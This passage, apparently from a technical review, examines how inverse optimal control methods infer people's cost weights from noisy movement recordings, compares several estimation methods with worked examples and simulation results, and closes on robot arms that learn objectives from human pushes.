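Bečanović and colleagues point out that many papers have used or recommended the residual method, but few have put the inferred weights back into the optimal control problem to see whether they reproduce the movement. This check could expose some badly wrong weights, though passing it wouldn't prove that the weights are right.

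To repair the method, Aswani and colleagues estimate the clean decisions along with the weights. They minimize the squared distance between the clean and recorded decisions, requiring the clean decisions to be exactly optimal under the weights. This applies trajectory fitting to decisions in general. The estimates converge to the true weights if different weights lead to different decisions, the recording errors average zero and are independent of the decisions, and some technical conditions hold. The independence assumption excludes some real errors, such as a camera's timing error.

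A computer can solve the inverse problem quickly if there is no noise, but they prove that finding the best weights with noise is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case quickly. One of their algorithms searches a grid of possible values and is practical for at most four or five parameters. Berret and colleagues' bar-touching analysis had seven independent weights, and trying ten values of each would mean ten million combinations.

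### Estimating the movement and the weights together

Rickenbach and colleagues keep the regression but evaluate J at an estimate of the clean commands instead of at the recorded ones. They assume that all the demonstrations are noisy copies of a single optimal sequence U*. The recording of demonstration d is

U_d = U* + n_d,

where n_d is the error. They offer two ways to estimate U* and β, depending on what the analyst knows about the errors.

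The first is Bayesian and assumes Gaussian errors, though their covariance Σ may be unknown. The analyst gives U, β and Σ prior distributions and then proceeds as follows.

1. Take the average of the recorded sequences as a first guess at U, and apply the ordinary residual method to it for a first guess at β.
2. Draw a random β from the values that are plausible given the current U.
3. Draw a random U that is plausible given this β. It has to lie near the recordings and also keep J(U)β near zero.
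4. Draw a random Σ that is plausible given how far the recordings lie from this U.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the last 300 draws.
6. Fix Σ at its average and search for the single most probable pair of U and β that respects the limits on the movement, starting from the sampled values.

The sampling in steps 2 to 5 is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. The analyst doesn't need to know the size of the noise, because it can be estimated from the spread of the recordings, but must decide how strictly J(U)β must equal zero. With nonlinear dynamics, step 3 has no simple formula, so the computer proposes small changes to U and accepts or rejects each one.

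The second approach is total least squares, for errors of unknown distribution. Ordinary least squares leaves the recording alone and asks how badly it violates the equation. Total least squares looks for the smallest change to the recording that makes the equation hold exactly. The analyst minimises

Σ_d (U − U_d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (U − U_d), subject to J(U)β = 0 and the limits on the movement.

The covariance Σ is again unknown, so the analyst guesses U and β, computes Σ from the distances between U and the recordings, solves the problem, and repeats with the new solution. In the running example, the best U is the average of the recorded commands, which converges to −9. The equation then gives an effort weight of 1/9.

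Rickenbach and colleagues prove a theorem about each approach. Both theorems require linear dynamics, quadratic cost terms, linear inequality constraints, and a solver that finds the global optimum. Under these conditions, the Bayesian estimate is the most probable one that satisfies the constraints, and it converges to the true values as demonstrations accumulate. The total-least-squares estimate of β also converges to the true value if the errors average zero.

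The theorems need a condition that the proofs omit, namely that the clean movement has only one explanation apart from the overall scale of the weights, which the analyst has to fix. With enough demonstrations the priors lose their influence, leaving only the violation of J(U)β = 0 plus the distance between U and U* to minimise. The true values bring both to zero, but so does U = U* with β = 0 or any other solution of J(U*)β = 0.

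The assumption of a single U* also makes estimation much easier. If every demonstration is the same sequence plus an error that averages zero, an analyst can average the recordings and then apply the old residual method. In the running example, this procedure is already consistent. The more elaborate methods should help mainly when there are few demonstrations or when the movement touches a limit.

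### How large the improvement is in simulations

They tested the methods on three simulated systems, repeating each test ten times. In the first, a force moves a mass on a damped spring, and the true weights are 10, 5 and 7. The second is the kinematic bicycle model of a steered vehicle, with noise in the steering. The third is a model of blood glucose in which the command is a dose of insulin. A dose can't be negative, so the noise can't be Gaussian, and they used total least squares for this system and the Bayesian method for the other two. The table gives the average root-mean-square error in the weights, with noise expressed as a percentage of the average optimal command.

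| System | Method | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring-damper | Least-squares residual | 2.38 | 1.41 | 2.89 |
| Spring-damper | Errors-in-variables | 0.57 | 0.73 | 1.05 |
| Bicycle | Least-squares residual | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.18 |
| Bicycle | Errors-in-variables | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Glucose | Least-squares residual | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Glucose | Errors-in-variables | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

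The new methods did better in every comparison. For the spring-damper at 5 per cent noise, the error fell from about a third of a typical weight to less than a tenth. For glucose at the same noise level, the improvement of 0.03 was smaller than the standard deviation of 0.042 across the repeats.

The bicycle results are the most dramatic and the hardest to interpret. If errors in the regressors caused the old method's failure there, cutting the noise from 20 to 5 per cent should have removed most of its error, but the error stayed at 3.2 and hardly varied between repeats. Most of that error probably has another cause, such as a movement from which some weights can barely be told apart, so this comparison is weaker evidence for the errors-in-variables diagnosis than it appears.

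The glucose test shows a different benefit. The recovered insulin sequence was about seven or eight times closer to the true one than the plain average of the demonstrations. Requiring the sequence to be optimal evidently helped remove the noise. But the glucose dynamics are nonlinear, so neither theorem applies, and Rickenbach and colleagues had to tune the solver very carefully to reach an acceptable solution.

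### Limits that vanish in a noisy recording

Noise can also hide that someone has reached a limit. Suppose the person in the running example can't command a move of more than 8 centimetres. From 10 centimetres away they would like to command 9, but they command 8. Raising the limit slightly would reduce the cost at a rate of 2.22 per centimetre, which is the limit's multiplier. An analyst who overlooks the limit mistakes its effect for a dislike of effort. They see the person stop 2 centimetres short and infer an effort weight of 2/8, or 0.25, when the true value is 0.111.

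The KKT conditions should prevent this mistake because they include a multiplier for the limit, but that multiplier must be zero unless the movement is exactly at the limit. When the limit is 8 centimetres, a noisy instrument might log 7.9 or 8.1, but practically never exactly 8. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025) point out that with such data the multipliers all become zero, so the analyst solves a problem without limits. Treating readings beyond the limit as if they lay on it allows a nonzero multiplier for the 8.1 reading, but not for the 7.9 reading.

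They replace the limit with a penalty that is zero inside it and grows in proportion to any violation. If the penalty per centimetre is at least as large as the multiplier, here 2.22, the person gains nothing by exceeding the limit, and the best command is still 8. They prove that this version yields the same weights as the original conditions when the recordings are exact. For noisy recordings, they use an approximation of the penalty that better tolerates readings on the wrong side of the limit. In three simulated systems, it outperformed the usual ways of relaxing the conditions.

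This is only a partial fix because, as Rickenbach and colleagues acknowledge, their estimate is still a least-squares one and so is generally biased by noise in the regressors. The 2023 methods avoid both problems in principle because they apply the limits to the clean commands, which can lie exactly on a limit. But that requires solving a kind of optimisation problem that is difficult for most available solvers.

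### Requiring exact optimality

Physical limits may not matter much for ordinary human movements. People rarely move at the edge of what they can do, so Bečanović and colleagues leave these limits out, which makes the problem much easier. Their version of trajectory fitting uses the same KKT conditions as the residual method but requires them to hold exactly. It lets the movement vary and minimises its distance from the recording, which is also the idea behind total least squares.

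This removes the need to solve a complete optimal control problem for every guess at the weights. In a simulated reach, the average computation time fell from 8.2 seconds to 0.55. However, a movement can satisfy the conditions without being optimal, since the slope of a cost is also zero at a maximum or a saddle point. That didn't happen in the tests, but they involved only one reach by a two-joint arm with simple dynamics, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

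With linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the conditions do guarantee an optimum. Zhang and colleagues use this guarantee in their estimator, whose consistency depends on the analyst knowing the starting state. The estimator can use either recorded states or commands. Each trial can have a different starting state and therefore a different optimal trajectory.

Their theorem also requires the starting states to vary enough. Someone who always starts from the same place might never reveal how much they mind certain errors. If there are n state variables, the movement must last at least n + 2 time steps. With exact recordings, n trials are enough to determine the weights if their second-to-last states are linearly independent. For a hand moving along a line, with position and velocity as its state, two such trials are enough.

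In simulations with 200 random systems and 200 trials of each, their estimates were generally more accurate than the residual method's. But they fix equal effort weights for all commands in advance and infer only the weights on the state. With a single command, this just sets the scale. With several, it assumes that no muscle or joint takes more effort to use than another, so any real difference in effort is wrongly attributed to how much the person cares about parts of the state. The theorem is also about the global optimum, which an ordinary solver may miss because the problem isn't convex.

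### When the person responds to noise

The main objection to the 2023 method is that it assumes a single optimal command sequence. People's muscles are noisy, and people respond to the result, so the best commands differ from trial to trial. The assumption would suit a machine that replays a fixed programme while a faulty instrument records it.

In the earlier two-step example, a person 10 centimetres from the target plans two commands of 4.74 centimetres each. Suppose a muscle twitch leaves the hand 6.26 centimetres away after the first step instead of 5.26. The best second command is then 5.64 centimetres. If an equal twitch in the other direction leaves the hand 4.26 centimetres away, the best second command is 3.84. Both commands are correct, but an analyst using the 2023 method treats each as 4.74 plus an error. The analyst also computes the hand's position from the commands, which puts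 it 5.26 centimetres away after the first step in both trials.

The weights still converge to the right values if Karg and colleagues' result for averages holds and every trial starts from the same place, because the recorded commands are then one optimal sequence plus a deviation that averages zero. However, the second command changes by 0.9 centimetres for every centimetre of twitch, which gives the gain directly, and the method discards this change as noise.

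The objection is serious outside that case. The responses may not average out to the noise-free plan if execution noise grows with the command or the dynamics are nonlinear. They also don't average out to it when the person sometimes reaches the limit of what they can command. Someone near that limit can command less after a helpful twitch but can't increase the command enough to respond fully to a harmful one.

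Some of the alternatives answer half of the objection. Zhang and colleagues give each trial its own optimal trajectory, which accounts for different starting points. Rickenbach and colleagues' first version of total least squares also has a separate clean sequence for each demonstration, and they merge the sequences only to reduce the number of unknowns. But each sequence is still a plan fixed at the start of the trial, so it doesn't change in response to what happens later. Constraint relaxation doesn't help, since it too assumes that the recordings scatter around one optimum.

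To avoid this problem completely, a method has to infer the cost function from how the person responds in each state rather than from a sequence of commands. Zhang and Ringh's later estimators do this for linear systems with quadratic costs. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, by Wang, Ringh and Zhang, extends the idea to nonlinear systems.

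### Correcting averages instead of movements

The 2026 method starts from the excess cost of a command, which is the expected present and future cost of choosing it in a given state, minus that of choosing the best command. The excess is zero for the best command and positive for any worse one. The analyst looks for weights under which no command has a negative excess and the person's own commands have an average excess of zero. A twitch only moves the person into a different state, where the same test applies. Because the excess includes expected future costs, the method can also account for execution noise, even noise that grows with the command, as long as the analyst's model of the dynamics includes that noise.

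In the running example, the excess cost is (q + r)(u + Lx)². Its average depends on only three moments (the averages of x², xu and u²), and recording errors distort these predictably. Suppose the displacements have a variance of 1, the gain is 0.9, and the recorded positions and commands both have independent errors with a variance of 0.1.

| Average of | True value | In the recording | After correction |
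|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xu | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| u² | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The measurement errors add 0.1 to the average of each square and don't change the average product, so an analyst who knows the error variance can subtract it. With the corrected values, the average of (u + Lx)² is 0.81 − 1.8L + L², or (L − 0.9)², which is zero only at the true gain, 0.9. The analyst doesn't need to work out where the hand was on any particular trial.

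Nonlinear systems need higher moments. If the errors are Gaussian with variance s, the average fourth power of the recorded position is the average fourth power of the true position x, plus 6s times the average of x², plus 3s². Each correction uses only lower moments, so the analyst can correct the moments in order, starting with the lowest. The method approximates the costs by polynomials, whose averages depend only on moments. It also checks the moments against the known dynamics, which predict the moments at each step from those at the previous one.

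The remaining problem is convex and therefore easy to solve. This is consistent with the hardness result of Aswani and colleagues, which concerns finding the weights whose predictions lie closest to the data. The 2026 method avoids that search by using knowledge of the noise that Aswani and colleagues don't assume the analyst has. The 2026 paper also criticises the errors-in-variables approach of Rickenbach and colleagues for lacking guarantees of consistency. This is a little unfair, since the approach does have guarantees for linear systems. However, they hold only if the solver finds the global optimum, which it may not do because the problem, unlike the one in the 2026 method, isn't convex.

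The main theorem is that the average excess cost under the inferred weights goes to zero as the number of trajectories, and then the degrees of the polynomials, grow without limit, so the person's behaviour becomes optimal for the inferred cost. The paper's conclusion goes further and describes the estimated cost as converging to the true one. That convergence would also require that no other cost, apart from a rescaled copy, makes the same behaviour optimal.

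In 100 tests on a simulated linear system, the method estimated three weights, scaled so that their squares added up to 1, from 256 short trajectories. The errors in the two weights on the state averaged almost zero, with standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.012. In a nonlinear heating system, the average error fell to about 0.02 with 512 trajectories at each of three noise levels. More data eventually stopped helping because the polynomials were too crude, but raising their degree reduced the error further. Both systems contained execution noise, and the simulated controller responded to it.

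The method requires the analyst to know the distribution of the recording errors, for instance from calibrating the instruments. In the example above, an analyst who assumes a variance of 0.15 instead of 0.1 will estimate the average of (u + Lx)² at the true gain as −0.09. A square can't average less than zero, so the analyst can detect this mistake. But assuming too small a variance leaves a positive remainder, which could equally come from a person who is not quite optimal.

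The analyst also needs a recording of the commands. Studies of people usually use the distance moved instead, which makes execution noise part of the recording error. The method requires that error to be independent of the state and the command, but motor noise that grows with the command violates this requirement. The method assumes that the mover knows the state exactly, so it does not remove the bias from sensor noise.

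## Models that include motor and sensor noise explicitly

People correct the error they think they have made, so an analyst who wants to know their preferences has to work out what they believed. Recording the movement more accurately doesn't help with this. Schultheis and colleagues address the problem by computing how probable a recorded movement is under any proposed cost weights, given noise in both the muscles and the senses. The analyst then looks for the weights that make the recording most probable.

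The calculation is awkward because the analyst sees only the movement. The next position depends on the command, which depends on what the person believes, which in turn depends on everything the person has sensed so far. Two people whose hands are in the same place may do different things next because they got there by different routes.

### From trial weights to a likelihood

The analyst starts with a model of the body and its noise, proposes some weights, and proceeds as follows.

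1. Solve the control problem that the person faces, using Todorov's method. This gives the feedback gain L and the filter gain K for each time step. When noise grows with the signal, each gain depends on the other, so the computer fixes K and finds the best L, then fixes L and finds the best K, until both settle.
2. Join the true state x and the person's estimate x̂ in a single system:
   x(t + 1) = Ax(t) − BLx̂(t) + execution noise
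   x̂(t + 1) = KHx(t) + (A − BL − KH)x̂(t) + K × sensor noise
3. Describe what the person may believe at the start by a Gaussian distribution, and use the joined system to predict the next state and the next belief together.
4. Compute how probable the recorded next state is under this prediction.
5. Use the recorded state to revise the distribution over the person's belief, and predict the following time step from there.
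6. Multiply the probabilities for all time steps and all trials. The product is the likelihood of the proposed weights.
7. Propose other weights and repeat, keeping those with the highest likelihood.

Modeling the true state x and the person's estimate x̂ jointly makes the problem manageable, because the two together are enough to predict the next step, though neither is alone. The analyst can then track a distribution over the person's current belief instead of the whole history of the movement.

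Step 3 needs an approximation because signal-dependent noise multiplies the belief by the noise, both of which are random, and the product isn't Gaussian. Schultheis and colleagues replace the product's distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, a method called moment matching. They checked this against 10,000 simulated reaches, using a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The difference was 0.0016, compared with 6.05 when they instead gave the noise a constant size equal to its true average.

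### Following one belief

The running example shows what the belief tracking does. A person expects displacements with a variance of 1 and senses them with an error variance of 0.25, as before. Their muscle noise is 30 per cent of the command and their effort weight is 0.111, so their gain is 0.833. Their hand is 1 centimetre from the target, and the recording is exact.

The person's estimate is 0.8 times whatever their senses report. The analyst therefore expects them to believe that they are 0.8 centimetres away, with a variance of 0.16. On average the hand should end up 1 − 0.833 × 0.8 = 0.334 centimetres from the target. The variance of its position is

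0.833² × [0.16 + 0.3² × (0.16 + 0.8²)] = 0.161.

The first 0.16 comes from not knowing the belief. The rest comes from muscle noise, which depends on the average squared belief because the command depends on the belief.

Now suppose the next recorded position is 0.6 centimetres. The Gaussian density there is 0.80, and this step contributes that value to the likelihood. The hand moved less than expected, so either motor noise shortened the movement or the person thought the hand was closer to the target than it was. The analyst weighs these explanations by their variances and lowers the estimate of the person's earlier belief from 0.8 to 0.58 centimetres.

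That revision affects the next step. Someone who thought they were 0.58 centimetres from the target and commanded a move of 0.48 now expects to be about 0.1 centimetres away. They will give the next sensory reading a weight of just under a half, and on average they will correct only 46 per cent of the remaining 0.6 centimetres. The belief-tracking model predicts this weak correction. An analyst who assumed perfect senses and muscles would compute an effort weight of 1.16 from it, about ten times the true value.

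### A further layer for the camera

Measurement noise enters as one more equation. The analyst records

o(t) = Sx(t) + camera error,

where S picks out the parts of the state that the equipment records. Since the true state is now uncertain too, the analyst tracks a joint distribution over the state and the person's belief, and revises both after each reading.

The camera error appears only in o, so it can't influence the person's belief or the next command. The likelihood therefore separates camera errors from muscle errors by how long they last, as the autocovariance test does, but it uses all the readings at once.

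The layer also removes the need to differentiate the recording. Velocity and acceleration are hidden parts of x, and the model's dynamics connect them to position, so small camera errors don't turn into large false jerks. However, the model assumes that camera errors have constant variance and are independent from one reading to the next. A slipped marker or a smoothing filter breaks that assumption.

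### How well the method recovers known weights

Schultheis and colleagues simulated reaches with separate weights on effort, the hand's final velocity and its final force, and fixed the weight on missing the target at 1. They generated 100 reaches for each of many combinations of true weights, then compared their method with two versions that use constant noise. One left out the signal-dependent noise. The other replaced it with constant noise of the correct average size, which an analyst of real movements would not know in advance.

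The errors are in the logarithms of the weights, and the paper does not name the base, so the table converts them both ways.

| Noise in the analyst's model | Error in log weights | As a factor, if natural logs | As a factor, if base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-dependent | 0.027 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Constant, with the correct average size | 0.702 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Signal-dependent part left out | 1.766 | 5.8 | 58 |

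Under either interpretation, leaving out the noise makes the estimates badly wrong. The middle row is perhaps more surprising, because that analyst assumes the right amount of noise but at the wrong times. Constant noise makes the simulated reaches scatter too much early on, and the estimated weights shift to compensate.

The paper reports the size of the errors but not their direction, and the figures in the table pool all three weights. The 1.766 therefore doesn't show that the effort weight was inflated. Fitting only average movements does inflate that weight, but a likelihood also depends on the scatter, and getting the amount of scatter wrong can push the weights in other directions, as it did in the maximum entropy method with a fixed temperature.

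The method also worked on simulated eye movements, apart from a few outliers, and on 2,000 randomly generated control problems with two effort weights each. In the reaching task, using ten times as many trials reduced the error to about a sixth of its original size.

Estimates became worse when the recording contained only the hand's position. The error was 0.04 for the effort weight, 0.11 for the weight on final velocity and 0.26 for the weight on final force. The inferred weights still produced nearly the same movements as the true ones, so Schultheis and colleagues suspect that different weights can explain the same positions. The effort weight was still estimated fairly well, but an analyst could not have detected the larger errors in the other two weights from how closely the model fit the movements.

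They then applied the position-only version to a rhesus monkey that earned rewards by reaching for a target and holding its hand there. Reaches simulated with the inferred weights look convincingly like the real ones, but the monkey's true weights are unknown, so the comparison can't show whether the inferred weights are correct. The model came from Todorov's work on human reaching, and only the weights were fitted to the monkey's data. If the monkey's muscles were noisier than the model assumes, the inferred effort weight would be too high.

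### Fitting the noise as well as the weights

Karg and colleagues treat the noise as unknown too. For any proposed weights and noise levels, their equations give the average movement and its variance at each moment, without simulating trials. The analyst compares these with the recorded averages and variances using a score, which is one minus the ratio of the squared misfit to the squared variation in the data. A perfect fit scores 1, and a score below 0 means the fit is worse than a flat line at the average.

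Searching over the weights and noise levels together would take too long, so the method alternates between them. It finds the best weights for the current noise levels, then the best noise levels for those weights, using a grid that gradually becomes finer in each search. The noise levels start at zero, so the first round treats the effects of noise as preferences, which is the error the method is meant to prevent.

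In the running example, later rounds of fitting correct the error. Suppose the analyst chooses the effort weight to match the average move of 8.33 centimetres, then chooses c, the relative size of the muscle noise, to match the standard deviation of 2.50 centimetres.

| Round | Effort weight | Muscle noise fitted next (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.201 | 0.327 |
| 2 | 0.094 | 0.295 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.301 |
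| 4 | 0.111 | 0.300 |

The estimate overshoots and then settles on the true weight because muscle noise is the only possible source of scatter in this example.

Their simulated reaches were harder. With constant noise, the search took about four minutes and recovered the effort weights well. With signal-dependent noise, it took almost 20 hours and got the effort weights wrong by 41 per cent. One of the weights on final velocity was nearly five times its true value, even though the fit scored 0.965 on the variance of one velocity and at least 0.996 on everything else. More recordings would not have helped, since the data were already the exact means and variances, as if from unlimited trials. Either the search stopped too early or these weights barely affect the quantities it matches.

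The method also uses only the variance at each moment, not the correlation between moments, which distinguishes muscle error from camera error. It has no term for measurement noise, so any camera error left in the recording counts as the person's own variability.

### Fourteen people at a steering wheel

Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Stochastic Optimal Control Models for Goal-Directed Human Movements*, then asked 14 people to turn a steering wheel so that a marker followed a line on a screen. The line jumped every second, and each jump required a 120-degree turn to the left or right. The wheel's speed rose and fell in a bell shape, much like the speed of a reaching hand.

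Three models were fitted to each person's turns in one direction and used to predict that person's turns in the other. One model had no noise, one had constant noise and one had signal-dependent noise.

| Model | Score for average angle | Score for average speed of turning |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.926 | 0.514 |
| Constant noise | 0.926 | 0.514 |
| Signal-dependent noise | 0.989 | 0.893 |

The first two rows are identical, as expected in theory, because constant noise doesn't change the average movement of a linear system. Including signal-dependent noise improved the prediction for every participant. Karg and colleagues set aside one participant whom no model described and another for whom the search had got stuck. For the rest, the fitted noise was always above 20 per cent of the command in each time step.

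This is the best evidence so far that leaving out signal-dependent noise distorts models of real people, but it doesn't show that the new effort weights are right. The model predicted variance very poorly, with an average score of −7.6 in the direction held back for testing. One person's peak variance was more than eight times as large in one direction as in the other, and 14 repetitions were probably too few to measure variability, according to the paper.

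That failure matters because, in the running example, the average move determines only the sum of the effort weight and c², so separating them requires the scatter. With 14 reaches, the standard error of the effort weight would be about 0.09, almost as large as the weight itself, and estimating it to within 10 per cent would take about 900 reaches. A turn of the wheel contains many commands and so provides more information, but some of the noise in the fitted model could still be the effect of a cost that the model lacks. This would be the reverse of the two-step reach described earlier, where an unnecessary cost had exactly the same effect as noise.

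Other researchers already use the method. *Study on Human-Variability-Respecting Optimal Control Affecting Human Interaction Experience* (2024) estimates each person's weights and noise levels from their movements and uses both in an automatic controller that shares the task with them. Any confusion between effort and noise would affect how that controller behaves.

### Arms, pendulums and other nonlinear systems

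A real arm turns about its joints, so its dynamics are nonlinear. In 2023, Straub and colleagues extended the belief-tracking likelihood to such systems by treating the dynamics as approximately linear close to the recorded movement. This requires a rough estimate of the person's commands, so they find the command that best explains each recorded step. They use these estimates only to decide where to make the linear approximation. The likelihood treats the commands as unknown, which avoids counting muscle noise as part of the person's choice.

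Besides sensory and motor noise, their model can include the kind of random choice that maximum entropy methods assume.

They compared the method with a maximum entropy method on four simulated tasks: reaching with a two-joint arm, walking to a target, swinging a pendulum upright, and moving a cart while balancing a pole on it. For each task they drew 100 sets of true values for the unknowns (the effort weight, the weight on final velocity, the motor noise and the sensor noise) and simulated 50 movements from each set. The table gives the median error as a fraction of the true value.

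| Task | Belief-tracking method | Maximum entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Navigation | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Cart pole | 0.41 | 3.82 |

These large differences overstate how poorly the maximum entropy method estimates preferences, because the figures combine the two cost weights with the two noise levels. The method was especially poor at estimating noise, which it was not designed to do. In the light-dark test, where a cost weight can be compared separately, the two methods estimated it about equally well.

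Even with the correct model of each task, the belief-tracking method (middle column) had a typical error of 31 per cent for navigation and 41 per cent for the cart pole, and it is unlikely to do better on human data.

### What a posterior adds

A search for the most likely weights returns a single answer, even when many others fit the data almost as well. Bayesian analysis instead gives a posterior distribution, which describes how probable each combination of weights and noise levels is given the data. The analyst must first supply a prior distribution describing what they knew before seeing the data.

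Suppose that in the running example the analyst knows the average move precisely but knows nothing about the scatter. The effort weight r and the muscle noise c then have to satisfy r + c² = 0.201. Every combination that does so fits equally well, from an effort weight of 0.201 with no noise to an effort weight of zero with 45 per cent noise. The analyst's conclusion about the effort weight therefore depends on what they already believed about the noise.

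| Prior belief about muscle noise | Effort weight (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Every value of c equally likely | 0.134 ± 0.060 |
| Every value of c² equally likely | 0.101 ± 0.058 |
| Measured separately as 0.30 ± 0.03 | 0.110 ± 0.018 |
| Measured separately as 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.111 ± 0.006 |
| Measured separately, but wrongly, as 0.25 ± 0.01 | 0.139 ± 0.005 |

The first two analysts would both say they had assumed nothing, yet they get different answers. Both posteriors are wide and include the truth, so they represent the uncertainty more honestly than reporting 0.201 does. Measuring the noise separately helps far more than choosing a clever prior. The last row is the dangerous case because the analyst is very confident but wrong, and more recordings of the same average would not reveal the error.

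Noise measured in one task may well be wrong for another. In the blob-tracking experiment, Straub and Rothkopf inferred more than twice as much sensory noise as a conventional test had shown. If they had fixed the noise at the conventional value, they would have had to attribute the sluggish tracking to something else, such as a higher effort cost.

Schultheis and colleagues suggest using their likelihood to sample from a posterior, but each evaluation takes about a second, so 20,000 would take more than five hours. For simpler tasks with one response per trial, Straub and colleagues (2024) greatly reduce the computing time by training a neural network to give the best action for any combination of costs, expectations and noise levels. The training needs no solved examples, because the training loss is the expected cost of the actions the network proposes. The network is trained once, which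 takes ten minutes, and drawing 20,000 posterior samples then takes about ten seconds. This method, called amortisation, also works for costs for which no formula gives the best action.

Some cost functions penalise overshooting a target more than undershooting it. People who stop short may have that preference, or they may expect targets to be closer than they are. In a simulation by Straub and colleagues, the posterior over the overshoot penalty and the expected distance was a diagonal band, so a stronger penalty went with a longer expected distance. Fixing either quantity at its true value improved the estimate of the other.

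Even with the simplest quadratic cost, some parameters still cannot be estimated separately. Responses in these tasks provide only three quantities: how strongly they depend on the true distance, their overall shift and their scatter. The model has four unknowns: the distance people expect, how sure they are of it, their sensory noise and their motor noise. Straub and colleagues therefore fixed the sensory noise at its true value when they tested this case.

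A posterior also depends on the assumed form of the cost function. One person in the human data had to produce forces between 10 and 160 newtons and did so quite accurately. The force this person seemed to expect differed greatly depending on which of seven cost functions the analyst used. Each posterior describes only the uncertainty under one cost function, and the posteriors can differ from each other by more than that uncertainty.

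*Study protocol TransTAM*, a plan for research on emotional disorders, proposes using the tracking framework to infer patients' motor variability and behavioural costs. It cites evidence that anxious people move with less variability and that people with depression find physical effort more costly. If the analysis confused noise with effort, a difference in how steadily two groups move could look like a difference in motivation.

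### Simulated people who fit the model too well

The most obvious weakness of these tests is that the simulated data come from the same kind of model that the analyst fits. The simulated person has the right dynamics, knows their own noise and plans optimally for it, so a method that leaves out the noise is bound to do worse. Such tests are necessary, since a method that can't recover weights from its own model is useless, but they don't show that people resemble the model.

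A person who ignores their own muscle noise would be a harder test. As in the earlier example, a model that includes signal-dependent noise would underestimate that person's effort weight, while a model without it would estimate the weight correctly.

Assuming the wrong kind of noise can bias the estimated effort weight even when the amount of noise is measured correctly. Suppose someone has an effort weight of 0.111 and muscle noise with a constant standard deviation of 2.5 centimetres. When the target is 10 centimetres away, their movements average 9 centimetres. An analyst who assumes that all the scatter grows with the command computes c = 2.5/9 = 0.28 and subtracts its square, which leaves an effort weight of 0.034, less than a third of the true value. Recording movements over several distances would expose this particular mistake. But Karg and colleagues have to assume in advance which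 noises are present and which parts of the body's state they affect, and they leave out random errors in the brain's own estimate because little is known about them. Schultheis and colleagues fixed all the noise levels in their examples.

Estimating more of the noise instead of assuming its values requires weaker assumptions but makes the weights harder to identify. Schultheis and colleagues estimated three weights very accurately when they knew the noise. Karg and colleagues estimated eight weights together with the noise, and their effort weights were off by 41 per cent even with perfect data. The two simulations differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough. Straub and colleagues warn about ambiguous estimates in both of their papers, and in the 2023 paper they expect the problem to get worse as the number of unknowns grows.

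An experiment could test whether a fitted model has separated motor noise from preferences. The experimenter would infer a person's weights, make their movements noisier by a known amount, for instance by disturbing the cursor in proportion to each command, and infer the weights again once the person had adapted. If the model accounts for the noise correctly, the effort weight should stay the same while the fitted noise rises. Turning the wheel the other way, as in the steering study, is a much weaker test because the noise and the importance of accuracy both stay roughly the same.

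## Robots that act on costs inferred from noisy people

When a robot acts on inferred weights, a mistake about someone's preferences changes how it moves. The harm depends on the use. A slightly overcautious reach matters little, but a robot that mistakes a clumsy push for a preference may start to tilt a full cup of coffee.

### Pushes that change more than the person meant

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup to a table, and someone sitting nearby pushes the arm down because it is too high for their liking. Under impedance control, the usual way to make an arm safe to touch, the arm yields like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that the push should also change the plan, since the person would not have pushed if the plan had been right.

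The robot represents a movement by a few features, such as the cup's height above the table summed along the path.

1. Bend the planned path in the direction of the push, keeping the ends fixed, and treat the result as the path the person wants.
2. Subtract each feature's total on the planned path from its total on the bent path.
3. Change the weights by the rule

   new weights = old weights − α × (features of bent path − features of planned path),

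   where α sets the speed of learning.
4. Plan again with the new weights and carry on with the task.

The paper uses rewards instead of costs, which reverses the sign. The rule comes from a maximum entropy model of the paths people want, so it treats everything the hand did as a choice. After an approximation, the log-probability of the bent path depends on the weights only through the difference in cost between that path and the planned one. Adding a Gaussian prior with variance α around the starting weights and maximising over the weights gives the rule.

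Ten people tested the rule on a seven-jointed arm. They had to get it to keep a cup upright, carry it lower, or keep it away from a laptop. People used less force and spent less time in contact with the learning robot than with one under impedance control, and its path was closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for impedance control, though they found it no more predictable. But each task had only one weight to learn, so a clumsy push could not make the robot learn a false preference about a second feature.

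With two weights, an accidental movement during a push can change a weight the person didn't mean to change. Suppose the weight on height is 0, the weight on tilt is 1, and α is 1. A push lowers the height feature by 0.4 but also tips the cup, which raises the tilt feature by 0.2. The weight on height rises to 0.4, as the person intended, but the weight on tilt falls to 0.8, as though the person now cared less about spills. These accidents don't average out if the cup starts upright, because a wobble to either side increases the tilt and so lowers the weight on it.

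Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) bring together the 2017 work and a 2018 follow-up in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. In the follow-up, the robot changes only one weight at a time, the one whose feature changed most. In the example, it would learn about height and ignore the tilt. They simulated a person who tended to pull the arm towards their own body while pushing it down. On average, this person corrected the original robot on 5.24 time steps and the one-feature robot on 3.56.

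Twelve people then tried both rules on a real robot arm. When the height and the cup's angle both needed correcting, the one-feature rule ended with weights significantly closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, it protected the cup's angle but learned the height significantly less well. In both tasks, the one-feature rule made fewer changes in the wrong direction. People also reported less need to undo what the robot had learned, but they pushed for as long and as hard as they did with the other rule.

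The rule assumes that the largest change is the intended one, so it fails when an accidental change is larger. If the push in the example had raised the tilt feature by 0.5, the robot would have learned only from the accidental change. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) presents a method that interprets successive pushes together, which could help when one push only corrects an accidental change from the previous one.

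### Pushes that no available cost explains

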